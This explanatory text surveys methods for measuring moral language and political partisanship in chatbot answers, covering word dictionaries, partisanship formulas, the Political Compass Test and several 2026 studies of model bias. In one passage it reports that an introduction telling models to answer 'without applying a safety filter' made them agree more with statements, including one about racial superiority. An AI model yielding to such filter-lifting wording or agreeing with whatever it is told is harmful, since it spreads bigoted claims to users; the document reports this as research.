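Stecker and Hopp compared pairs of instruments using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when both rank the manifestos in the same order and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The only notable agreement was between MFD 1.0 and MFD 2.0. The eMFD was unrelated to either, although all three are word lists. CCR agreed slightly with MoralBERT and the eMFD, and embedding similarity agreed with almost none of the other instruments.

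The middle column below shows that the instruments also differed in how the foundations relate to each other. The last column shows whether a party's position on cultural issues predicted its moral language. Experts had rated this position on a scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist.

| Instrument | Correlations between its own categories | Link with the party's cultural position |
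|---|---|---|
| MFD 1.0 | Almost none | Several, including less fairness language in traditionalist parties |
| MFD 2.0 | Almost none | Similar to MFD 1.0 |
| eMFD | Mostly 0.3 to 0.5, but negative between virtue and vice | Mostly none |
| Embedding similarity | Mostly 0.6 to 0.9 | Mostly none |
| CCR | 0.2 to 0.8 | A few, including more fairness language in traditionalist parties |
| MoralBERT | −0.5 to 0.5 | A few |

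A researcher using MFD 1.0 would therefore report that traditionalist parties talk less about fairness, while one using CCR would report from the same manifestos that they talk more about it. I would not put much weight on any single result in the last column. Expert ratings were available for only 92 of the manifestos, and six instruments with ten categories each make up to 60 tests, of which about three would look significant by chance. The evidence that the instruments disagree is much stronger, because it comes from all 810 manifestos.

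The correlations in the middle column also cast doubt on the tweet study, because Wang and Inbar used embedding similarity with the same seed words, though with different word vectors. If scores for different foundations are that closely correlated, the ten Democratic leads may be closer to one lead measured ten times. The speeches suggest that the scores do capture some differences between foundations, since the authority virtues went in the opposite direction from most categories.

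MFD 1.0, the oldest dictionary, performed worse in translation. Stecker and Hopp used translated versions of it to score manifestos in their original language, then compared the results with the English scores for the same documents. The correlations ranged from 0 to a little over 0.5, depending on the language and the foundation. For CCR they were mostly around 0.6. Anyone claiming that a chatbot has different moral priorities in German and in English would need to rule out that the difference comes from the word lists rather than the chatbot's answers.

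Because the instruments disagree, most of them must be wrong about something, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. The closest available check was the manifestos' existing human coding for a category called "traditional morality". CCR matched that coding far better than the other instruments did, which is evidence in its favor, but traditional morality is only one part of what the five foundations cover.

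### The same word with a different meaning

Even if the dictionaries agreed perfectly, their word counts would not show what a speaker means by a word. In *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, Kraft and Klemmensen (2023) argue that liberal and conservative politicians use similar moral words but attach different meanings to them. They used MFD 2.0 to find sentences containing a moral word in American and British political speeches. They then deleted the word and computed a vector that roughly represents what the rest of the sentence is about. If liberals and conservatives mean the same thing by "loyal", they should use it in similar sentences.

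The sentences differed systematically, most clearly for loyalty in the United States and for fairness in Britain. The gap seemed wider when politicians spoke to their own supporters than when they addressed the nation.

"Different meanings" may be a little strong. If one politician speaks of loyalty when discussing trade unions and another when discussing soldiers, they may share an idea of loyalty but disagree about who deserves it. Kraft and Klemmensen also looked at presidential debates, where both candidates have to discuss the same topics, and report that the debates support their main findings. Either way, two speakers can look alike in a word count when they differ in a way that matters politically, as with the earlier answers that defended a progressive tax and a flat tax as fair.

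### Four ways a count goes wrong

Negation is the best-known problem with counting moral words, but it distorts a five-score profile less than people might expect. "The cap would not harm borrowers" counts toward care, reasonably, because the writer treats harm to borrowers as something that matters. The count is wrong when a sentence dismisses a consideration. "This isn't a question of equity" counts toward fairness in MFD 2.0, although the writer is refusing to argue from fairness. Negation matters more if a study scores virtue and vice words separately.

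Quotation is a more serious problem because every moral word counts toward the whole text's score, no matter whose view it expresses. "Lenders call the cap unjust" raises the fairness count even if the next sentence explains why the lenders are wrong.

Some dictionary words appear in a text because of its topic, whatever values it expresses. "Security" is a care word in MFD 1.0, so an answer about network security would score for care each time the word appeared. "Nurse" is a care word in MFD 2.0, so a purely financial argument about hospital staffing that mentions nurses would also score for care.

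Counting words also leaves out context, which causes errors in both directions. "A fair number of borrowers" contains a fairness word but makes no moral claim. "Some borrowers eat once a day to keep up with the payments" is a strong appeal to care, but it has no word like "suffer" or "harm" for the program to find.

### Why chatbot answers are probably harder

The rest of this discussion of errors is inference from how word counting works and how chatbots tend to write. The studies above tested people's posts, speeches and manifestos, and the error rates they found may not apply to model text.

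Quotation is probably the worst problem when counting moral words in chatbot answers, because chatbots so often report both sides. Suppose an answer says that supporters of a cap on payday loans believe the loans harm borrowers, and that opponents believe a cap is unjust to lenders. "Harm" counts toward care and "unjust" toward fairness, whatever position the answer then takes, if any. If most models describe the same public debate, their profiles will look alike even if their conclusions differ.

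People also quote others, but their choice of quotes can be evidence of their values. In the Facebook data, people with strong sanctity concerns posted more Bible verses. A chatbot that lists the arguments on each side because the user asked for them gives much weaker evidence of its own leanings. Which arguments it lists first and how much space it gives each one still provide some evidence, but a word count captures this only roughly.

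Topic words are a bigger problem for a similar reason. People choose what to post about, which is partly why posts about sports or prayer helped predict questionnaire scores. With a chatbot, the user usually chooses the topic. If one model's users ask about nursing and another's ask about tax law, the difference in care words comes mostly from the users' questions.

Safety advice adds moral words that have nothing to do with the argument. Take the 60-word answer from the previous section that supported a cap on grounds of fairness. Under MFD 2.0 it had four hits for fairness and one for loyalty, which gave fairness a share of 0.8. Now add one sentence at the end:

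> If the debt makes you suffer, or you could come to harm, speak to a nurse today.

"Suffer", "harm" and "nurse" count as three hits for care. Fairness falls to 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5, and care rises from 0 to 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375, but the argument for the cap hasn't changed. Two models that reason the same way could therefore have quite different profiles because one company trained its model to add more warnings. Researchers should count the warnings if they want to describe everything users read, but remove them before comparing the models' political arguments.

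Hedging is a milder problem. A moral word count scores "Some people might consider this unjust" the same as "This is unjust", though the first is a much weaker claim.

### How much text a comparison needs

Moral words are rare enough that small samples can produce differences by luck. Suppose that care words make up 0.5% of one model's text and 0.6% of another's. If each model contributes n words, and each word is independently a care word or not, the standard error of the gap is:

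standard error = √[(0.005 × 0.995 + 0.006 × 0.994) ÷ n] = √(0.01094 ÷ n)

A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously when it is at least two standard errors wide. The gap here is 0.001, so the standard error can be at most 0.0005. Solving for n gives 0.01094 ÷ 0.0005², or about 44,000 words per model. At that length, the first model would have used about 220 care words and the second about 264.

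Even this is optimistic, because if the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time. A researcher would need roughly 86,000 words per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

The words are not independent either. An answer that mentions harm once is likely to mention it again, so 300 words from one answer carry less information than 300 words from 300 answers. A standard correction multiplies the required sample by:

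1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of words per answer, and ρ measures how much more alike words in the same answer are than words from different answers. Assuming answers of 300 words and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 4, so the 44,000 words become about 175,000, or some 580 answers from each model. For the same total number of words, many short answers are therefore better than a few long ones.

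The average participant in the Facebook study had written 1,158 words. If 0.5% of those words matched a foundation's dictionary, that would be about six matches, and chance alone could easily make it four or eight. This is one reason the dictionaries predicted individuals' scores so poorly.

Explicit moral content is rare in ordinary talk as well. Researchers recorded snippets of daily conversation from 542 Americans, and human coders found moral content in 4.7% of the snippets. A classifier found it in 2.2% of about 112,000 Facebook posts. When asked, people estimate that about a fifth of their own conversation touches on morality. The first two percentages are shares of snippets and posts, not words, so they can't be used directly in the formula. But they suggest that a random sample of chatbot use, much of which is presumably code, recipes and homework, would contain very few moral words.

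Comparing models on political questions takes less text. If care words make up 5% of one model's answers and 6% of another's, the same relative gap as before, the difference reaches two standard errors with about 4,200 words per model, before the correction for clustering. But the result applies only to answers on political questions.

Sampling error is the easiest of these problems to solve, since a chatbot, unlike Facebook users, can produce as much text as a researcher can pay for. It is also the least important, because a million words would show very precisely how often a model writes "harm" but would not help separate the model's own arguments from the ones it reports.

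### Checks worth making

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with several instruments. Stecker and Hopp recommend that researchers justify their choice of instrument for the question at hand, and it helps to make that choice before seeing the results. Agreement between MFD 1.0 and MFD 2.0 is weak support for a finding, because those two tend to agree anyway. Agreement between MFD 2.0, the eMFD and a trained classifier would be much more convincing. Several dictionaries can still make the same mistake, because none of them distinguishes a quoted argument from an endorsed one.

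Matching the topics deals with a different source of error, and studies of politicians have found that it matters a great deal. *Similar Moral Values, Different Agendas*, an analysis of 1,578,057 posts by members of Congress between 2019 and 2023, found that their moral language is issue-specific. *Broadening the study of morality in multiparty settings through a novel dictionary* (2024) likewise found that parties' moral appeals depend on the issue as well as on ideology.

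Matching is easy with chatbots because a researcher can give every model the same questions and compare the answers to each one. It also makes sense to leave out any dictionary word that appears in the question. If the question is about nurses' pay, every model will write "nurse", and the count will mostly reflect the length of the answer.

The most informative check, and the most laborious, is to have people read a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. For each answer, the readers mark which foundations its own argument relies on and, separately, which appear only in views it reports or in safety advice. If the moral word count and the readers agree on whether care is present in 160 of 200 answers, the agreement rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

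Overall accuracy matters less here than whether the errors are the same for every model. If the count exaggerates care by the same amount in two models, it can still show which appeals to care more. If it exaggerates care only in the model that adds more warnings, the comparison is misleading even if average accuracy is high. The readers' labels should therefore be broken down by model as well as by foundation, which takes a larger sample. For two models, 200 answers from each would be a reasonable start.

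## How is a partisanship score computed, and what does it leave out?

A partisanship score is one number that places a model's outputs between left and right, or between two parties. Unlike a moral word count, which scores "the cap is unjust" and "the loans are unjust" the same, it depends on which side an answer takes. Researchers compute it by counting partisan answers to survey questions, giving the model a political questionnaire, or having people or other models judge what it writes. These methods can give different results for the same model.

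### Counting partisan answers

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, put American survey questions to 43 models. Four of the topics divide the two parties sharply: the presidential election, immigration, abortion, and which party handles various issues better. Each question went to each model ten times, and the team coded every answer as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. The basic score is:

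directional score = (Democratic answers − Republican answers) ÷ all answers

It runs from −1 (all Republican) to +1 (all Democratic). A model with seven Democratic answers, one Republican and two neutral gets 0.6. So does a model with six Democratic answers and four neutral, although it never took the Republican side. Peng and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a factor that shrinks as the answers spread over more categories:

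entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

weighted score = directional score × (1 − entropy ÷ log₂ 3)

Here p is the share of answers in each category. Entropy is 0 when all the answers fall in one category and log₂ 3, about 1.58, when they are split evenly across three categories. The first model has an entropy of 1.16 and a weighted score of 0.16, and the second has an entropy of 0.97 and a weighted score of 0.23.

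The weighting doesn't stop a model from looking neutral when its Democratic and Republican answers cancel out, though this is one of the problems it is meant to solve. Ten neutral answers give a directional score of zero, as do five Democratic and five Republican ones, and multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero. Reporting the entropy next to the score would separate the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

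The team could score 41 of the models, all released between April 2023 and September 2024. The average weighted score was 0.23, which is mildly Democratic. No model was "right-leaning", which would have required a score below −0.4, but one reached −0.39, so that finding depends heavily on the cutoff. Many models also declined to answer. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, gave a valid answer only 45% of the time on average, so their scores reflect only the questions they answered.

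Peng and colleagues also measured how much concern the answers showed about less partisan topics, such as climate change and discrimination. The cluster of models whose answers showed the most concern about discrimination included some with Democratic scores and some with Republican ones. The researchers take this as a reason not to rely on a single axis.

### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test presents 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and scores the answers on two axes, each from −10 to +10. One axis runs from economic left to economic right, and the other from socially libertarian to socially authoritarian.

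The scoring is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. Each option has a fixed weight on one axis, and a coordinate is the sum of the chosen options' weights on that axis plus a constant. Eighteen statements count toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social one. The remaining statement, about restricting monopolies, has no effect on either.

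The economic coordinate depends on only 18 statements, so changing one answer from one extreme to the other moves it by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 on the social coordinate for a social statement. Answering at random would produce economic coordinates with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a single run that puts a model at −2 is weak evidence that the model leans left.

Most published coordinates come from asking the questions in only one way. Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 configurations for each model, varying the language, introductory text, wording of the instructions, and order and labels of the options. They tested eight models with downloadable weights, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. On average, the larger models scored as economically left and libertarian, as earlier studies had found. But changing the language alone often moved a coordinate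 by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and prompts that stress particular moral foundations can also move it.

Some wordings had much larger effects. One introduction told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this introduction moved all 12 model variants toward the authoritarian end, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Much of the shift seems to come from models agreeing more with whatever a statement claims. For example, agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on the four-option scale.

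A position near the center is also hard to interpret. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, scored near the center, but its answers pointed left and right, and toward liberty and authority, equally often, as they would if it were guessing. The researchers also averaged over reversed orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would end up at the center too. Without that averaging, the same model would be about 4.4 points from the center on the social axis, though neither position would reflect any political content.

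Asking a capable model to be moderate can make it express roughly the same leanings more mildly. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, the share of economic answers at the extremes of the scale fell from 61% to 21%, but the share that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. The coordinates would also move toward the center if the model's answers switched sides on some issues, so they can't show which change occurred.

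The center of the scale isn't the average voter's position. The test dates from 2001, and what counts as moderate may have changed since then and may differ between countries.

### Ratings by readers and by developers

Questionnaires force a model to make choices that users rarely ask it to make. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), instead had about 10,000 Americans read models' answers to political questions and rate which way they leaned. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant in most models, though Republicans saw more of it. These ratings measure how an answer comes across, which is probably what matters most to a company worried about losing users' trust. They also depend on who the readers are, so if the public moved to the right, the same answers would look more left-wing.

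OpenAI and Anthropic have each published their own test, and neither places a model on a left-right scale. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, uses a model to grade answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, and refusing without good reason. A higher score means more bias, in either direction. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, gives a model paired requests for the same task from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and checks whether it helps equally with both. A model could do well on Anthropic's test and still lean left whenever a user asks a question without naming a side.

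### What the tests of 2026 found

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six models on political questions that researchers had designed, as Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Each model was scored by the share of its answers that presented only left-leaning arguments, the share that presented only right-leaning arguments, and the share that presented both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments, and one answer presented only right-leaning arguments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, leaned left, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

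A month earlier, the company Forum AI had found the opposite about Grok after asking four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aligned with the left, while Grok's mostly tilted right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Both results could be correct, since the questions and the definitions of bias differed, so a claim that Grok leans left or right is incomplete without the name of the test.

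The largest of these studies, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), covers writing tasks. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, the researchers asked six models for analyses, speeches, social media posts and other texts on 107 political proposals. They used 77 kinds of task and three framings (neutral, favorable and unfavorable), making 148,302 requests in all. Another model then labeled each text on a scale from +2 (only supports the proposal) to −2 (only opposes it). The team has not yet finished checking these labels against human judgments.

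A model's position on a proposal is the average label of its texts in the neutral framing. Its distance from a party is the average gap between the model's position and the party's over the 97 proposals on which all eight parties had a recorded position:

distance = Σ |model's position − party's position| ÷ 97

The middle columns of the table count the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were purely supportive or neutral. The last four columns give distances to some of the parties, which range from the Left Party to the nationalist Sweden Democrats.

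| Model | Purely supportive | Neutral | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21 | 31 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 11 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini | 27 | 43 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral | 31 | 22 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT | 2 | 77 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 50 | 9 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

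Every model was closest to the center-left Social Democrats, but for Grok the center-right Moderates were practically tied with them. None of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release about the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), summarizes this as no clear preference for any party.

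The parties' positions are always ±1 or ±2, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts, with a position of 0 on everything, would have the smallest distance to whichever party gave the mildest answers. Some of the apparent closeness to the Social Democrats could come from this rather than from agreement.

The models differ more clearly on single issues than in their averages. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok's position was +1.22, while the other five models averaged −0.03. Grok was also more favorable than the others to deporting people for minor offenses and to banning burqas in public. But its overall distance from the Social Democrats was almost the same as Claude's.

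OpenAI's model gave mostly one-sided answers in the Washington Post's American test but mostly neutral texts in the Swedish one. The tests differed in country, language and questions, and possibly in model version. Answer length is another likely reason for the different results. According to AInauten's summary of the Post's article (2026), the Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. The Swedish texts could run to several hundred words.

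Other countries' results mostly fall at or left of the center. Chatbots that took a Danish voting quiz landed near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). In a Japanese study, *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) described 36,300 invented voters to five models and asked whom each voter should support. All five converged on the Communist Party for voters with left-leaning views. A single left-right score would not show which left-wing party the models had picked.

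### Turning a profile into one number

A moral-foundation profile can also become a partisanship score. Since American liberals tend to score higher on care and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, authority and sanctity, the obvious formula is:

score = care + fairness − loyalty − authority − sanctity

Gabriel Simmons has used this weighted sum on text written by language models. It makes the loss of information easy to see. Take two models with these foundation shares:

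| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Models A and B have identical partisanship scores, but their moral-foundation profiles differ. Model A's outputs appeal to care twice as much as to fairness, while Model B's do the reverse. Authority's share is four times as large in Model A as in Model B.

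Because the five shares add up to 1, the binding foundations have whatever share care and fairness leave over. The formula therefore simplifies to:

score = 2 × (care + fairness) − 1

A score of 0.20 means only that care and fairness together have a share of 0.60. Care's share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.60.

The five shares sum to one, so only four can vary independently. Holding the score fixed leaves three independent ways for profiles to differ: share can shift between care and fairness, between loyalty and authority, or between authority and sanctity. Every other difference that the score misses is a combination of these shifts. Model B, for instance, has 0.20 less care and 0.20 more fairness than Model A. It also has 0.15 less authority, offset by a total of 0.15 more loyalty and sanctity.

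Questionnaire ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so all five can vary independently, and the score misses four directions of variation. A fixed total would rule out one of these, a change in the overall level of the ratings. For example, if a model rates care and fairness 0.3 points higher each and the three binding foundations 0.2 points higher each, the two changes of 0.6 cancel and the score stays the same.

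The score loses little of the difference between American liberals and conservatives. In the relevance ratings that Graham and colleagues published in 2012, liberals' means differed from conservatives' by +0.57 on care, +0.67 on fairness, −0.12 on loyalty, −0.44 on authority and −0.69 on sanctity. The squares of these gaps add up to 1.46, which is the squared distance between the two groups. The part along the direction of the score is the squared difference in scores divided by five, or 2.49² ÷ 5 = 1.24, so the score captures about 85% of the squared distance. It captures none of the squared distance between Models A and B. The formula works for people because their moral differences partly correspond to politics, and researchers have to measure whether the differences between models do so in the same way.

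### When a model agrees with everything

The weighted sum has another flaw when the inputs are ratings. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements, or to rate them high, whatever they say. Suppose it adds the same amount c to all five ratings. Two of them count positively and three negatively, so:

new score = old score + 2c − 3c = old score − c

A model that agrees with everything therefore looks more conservative. The liberals' mean relevance ratings from the same data (4.00, 3.78, 2.60, 2.44 and 2.33) give a score of 0.41. If every rating were half a point higher, the score would be −0.09, even though the liberals would still rank the concerns in the same order.

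The remedy is to compare averages instead of sums:

difference = (care + fairness) ÷ 2 − (loyalty + authority + sanctity) ÷ 3

Now c is added to both averages, so it cancels out of their difference. The liberals' difference stays at 1.43 after the half-point increase, compared with 0.40 for conservatives.

Converting the ratings to shares removes the effect of multiplying every rating by the same factor, but not the effect of adding a constant to every rating, which pulls all five shares toward 0.20. A profile with five equal shares has a weighted sum of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so zero on that scale is not a neutral point.

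Acquiescence can distort even the difference of averages near the top of the scale. Suppose a model rates care and fairness at 4.7 and the binding foundations at 2.4, on a scale that ends at 5. If acquiescence pushes ratings up by a point, the binding foundations rise to 3.4 but care and fairness can rise only to 5, so the difference falls from 2.3 to 1.6.

Scores based on partisan positions have the same weakness if agreeing usually counts toward the same side. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) used 200 yes-or-no questions in which "yes" always favored more economic or personal freedom. They showed models a few example answers from the left or from the right and measured how the number of yeses changed. When they reversed the questions, so that "yes" favored less freedom, most of the smaller models shifted in the opposite direction to the expected one. Bianchi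 and colleagues suspect that the models had seen such questionnaires in training. A simpler possibility is that the examples changed how readily the models said "yes", which a count of yeses cannot distinguish from a change in politics. The paper's last experiment mixed both kinds of question, which is the usual protection against this problem.

The results in Sweden were similar. Apart from Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although those proposals point in opposite political directions. Under neutral framing, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. The wording of the requests probably contributed, since some of the "neutral" ones asked for an essay on *why* Sweden should do something.

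### Where libertarians end up

Libertarians are the standard example of people whom a single left-right axis places badly. The questionnaire that Bianchi and colleagues expanded comes from a 1996 article by the philosopher J. C. Lester on why libertarianism is not right-wing. It has ten questions about economic freedom, such as whether the state should stop subsidizing art, and ten about personal freedom, such as access to contraception and abortion.

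A consistent libertarian might answer "yes" to all 20 questions. A single axis usually counts economic freedom as right-wing and personal freedom as left-wing, so the ten yeses on each side cancel out and the libertarian scores in the center. Someone who answered "no" to all 20, and wanted the state to control both the economy and private life, would get the same score.

Libertarians' moral profiles show a similar pattern. Ravi Iyer and colleagues surveyed 11,994 self-described libertarians for *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (2012). Libertarians put individual liberty first and endorsed other moral principles more weakly than liberals and conservatives did. Their concern for care and fairness was closer to conservatives', while their low concern for the binding foundations was closer to liberals'.

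An invented libertarian, with the conservatives' mean ratings for care and fairness and the liberals' for the other foundations, shows how the weighted sum treats such a profile. The table compares this libertarian with a moderate halfway between the two groups, and with someone who has the higher of the two groups' mean ratings on every foundation.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Score |
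|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3.72 | 3.45 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.68 | −0.8 |
| Libertarian | 3.43 | 3.11 | 2.60 | 2.44 | 2.33 | −0.8 |
| High on everything | 4.00 | 3.78 | 2.72 | 2.88 | 3.02 | −0.8 |

All three get the same score, halfway between liberals (0.4) and conservatives (−2.1). Their differences of averages are also close, ranging from 0.8 to 1.0. But the five ratings show that the libertarian is less concerned about everything than the other two.

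### What the profile misses

A partisanship score also contains information that a moral-foundation profile lacks, including which side of a policy debate a text supports. Care can be a reason to support or oppose a payday loan cap, just as fairness can be a reason to support a progressive or a flat tax. For example, someone could oppose the cap because poor families who lose access to legal credit may turn to violent loan sharks.

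The profile also leaves out whose loyalty or authority is at stake. Voelkel and Brandt (2019), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, measured how much this matters for people by randomly giving 542 Americans either the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire or a version in which every item named liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. For example, "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became a statement about justice for people who are liberal.

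Each slope in the table shows how much a foundation score changed with each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale of political identification. A positive slope means conservatives scored higher. An asterisk marks slopes that were not distinguishable from zero.

| Foundation | Items name liberals | Middle-class people | Original wording | Items name conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
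| Fairness | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.04* |
| Loyalty | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Authority | −0.06* | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Sanctity | 0.05* | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With the original wording, the most conservative participants would score about 1.6 points higher on authority than the most liberal ones (six steps of 0.27 points). When the items named liberals, the authority gap disappeared and the loyalty gap reversed. The group named in the items had a clear effect on every foundation except care. But conservatives still scored higher on all three binding foundations when the items named middle-class people, so favoring one's own side doesn't fully explain the usual difference.

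A second experiment, with 416 people and vignettes instead of statements, found that the target's politics affected judgments about care too. Conservatives judged harms more harshly than liberals did when the target was conservative, and less harshly when the target was liberal. In one authority vignette, a student calls her professor a fool, and the experimenters changed only whether the professor was liberal or conservative.

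A model's profile likewise doesn't record whose authority or suffering its outputs invoke. Two studies from 2026 measured more directly whose side models take. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by governing and opposition politicians in 23 countries and recorded which ones models supported. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian politicians and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. Loyalty scores alone might not reveal such a preference, because a government and its enemy can both appeal to patriotism.

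Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, swapped the countries' names in otherwise identical descriptions of war crimes and other violations of international law. All seven models they tested treated the two sides less evenly when the countries were in conflict or political tension than when they were fictional or had no recent conflict. The differences were mostly in loaded wording and in which side was blamed. A model could condemn the killing of civilians in both versions, and so score high on care both times, while calling one army's attack a security operation and the other's an invasion.

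Partisanship scores don't fully capture which policy or side an answer supports, or whose suffering, rights or authority it invokes, since many wars have no left and right side. A human reader who is already labeling answers by foundation could label both of these with little extra work.

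## What moral vocabulary do language models use when they write?

When a prompt names a political side, a language model's moral vocabulary shifts roughly as surveys of liberals and conservatives would predict. The best evidence comes from models now several generations old. Researchers know much less about the moral vocabulary models use when the prompt names no side.

### Writing as a liberal or a conservative

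*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) was the first detailed study to use the dictionaries on model text. In each prompt, Simmons described something a person did, named a political identity, and asked the model to defend or condemn the act, for example by giving a liberal's view of "the moral arguments for why this is a moral thing to do". The 3,000 scenarios came from two existing collections, and half described acceptable behavior. Simmons used each scenario in four prompts (liberal or conservative, moral or immoral), for 12,000 prompts per model.

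The four models were one version of OpenAI's GPT-3, two of its successor GPT-3.5, and OPT-30B, a model from Meta with 30 billion parameters. Each answer was about 50 words long. Simmons scored the answers with MFD 1.0, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD, merged virtue and vice, and converted the scores to foundation shares. The effect for a foundation is:

effect = share in the liberal answer − share in the conservative answer

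The two answers in each pair respond to the same scenario and argue for the same verdict, and the effect is averaged over all pairs. If the model's text follows the human pattern, the effect should be positive for care and fairness and negative for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Across five foundations, four models and three dictionaries, 49 of the 60 average effects were in the predicted direction. The other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

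This is good evidence of imitation, though weaker than 49 out of 60 suggests. The three dictionaries scored the same answers, so they don't provide three independent tests. The shares also add up to 1, so the five effects for any model and dictionary must add up to zero. If the liberal prompt raises the share for care, the share for at least one other foundation has to fall.

The results for some foundations also depend on the wording. Simmons tested five prompt styles with each of three dictionaries, for 15 combinations. The liberal prompt produced more care language and less authority language in all 15, and more fairness language in 13. Sanctity was less consistent, and loyalty was the least consistent. With one dictionary, the liberal prompt produced more loyalty language in every style, while with another it produced less or the same amount.

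The experiment can't show which way a model leans by default, because a model can imitate both sides well and still lean left, right or neither way when nobody asks it to imitate anyone. If care's share were 0.10 higher in one model's answers than in another's, whichever side the prompt named, the extra 0.10 would cancel out when the share in the liberal answers was compared with the share in the conservative answers by subtraction.

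### Does the vocabulary fit the situation?

A model could pass the test above by adding a few stock words for each party, whatever the scenario. Simmons therefore also checked whether the words suit the situation, using 1,300 short descriptions of actions, 260 for each foundation. Human annotators had agreed unanimously on which foundation each action involved. One of the GPT-3.5 models used every foundation's words more often when the action involved that foundation than it did on average.

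A harder test used 170 everyday situations, each with at least four judgments written by people. Averaging the foundation shares of the human judgments gives a consensus for each situation, and the test compares two distances:

model's distance = average of |model's share − consensus share|

person's distance = average of |one person's share − consensus share|

The model's words suited the situation, but its mix of moral foundations generally differed from the consensus more than an individual person's did.

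The comparison is slightly biased against the model because each person's own text is part of the consensus. With four writers, this shrinks a person's distance to three-quarters of what it would be if the consensus came only from the other three. It isn't clear how much of the gap would remain after correcting for this.

### One score and five effects

Simmons sums up each model's imitation in a single number, which is the weighted sum described earlier, applied to the effects instead of the shares. A high score means that the model's text changes a lot between the two identities, in the direction that the human surveys predict. Like the earlier score, it can't show which foundations moved. These two invented models have the same score:

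| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | +0.01 | +0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Model D | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.08 |

The numbers are made up, but real models show the same contrast. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, fairness rose most under the liberal prompt and sanctity rose most under the conservative one, as in Model C. In GPT-3.5, care and authority changed most, as in Model D. Someone who used these models to simulate conservative voters would get arguments more about purity from OPT and more about obedience and tradition from GPT-3.5. Simmons suspects that differences in training explain the contrast but did not test this.

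The study also tested whether larger models imitate better. The correlation between a model's size and its score was 0.69 among five OPT models and 0.23 among four GPT-3 models. With only five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence either way.

Adding the two GPT-3.5 models to the GPT-3 family raises the correlation between size and imitation to 0.84, which would be significant for six models. But the GPT-3.5 models showed stronger imitation than the largest GPT-3 model, which has the same 175 billion parameters, so size can't explain that difference. Their training is a more likely explanation, because they had also trained on computer code and gone through additional fine-tuning.

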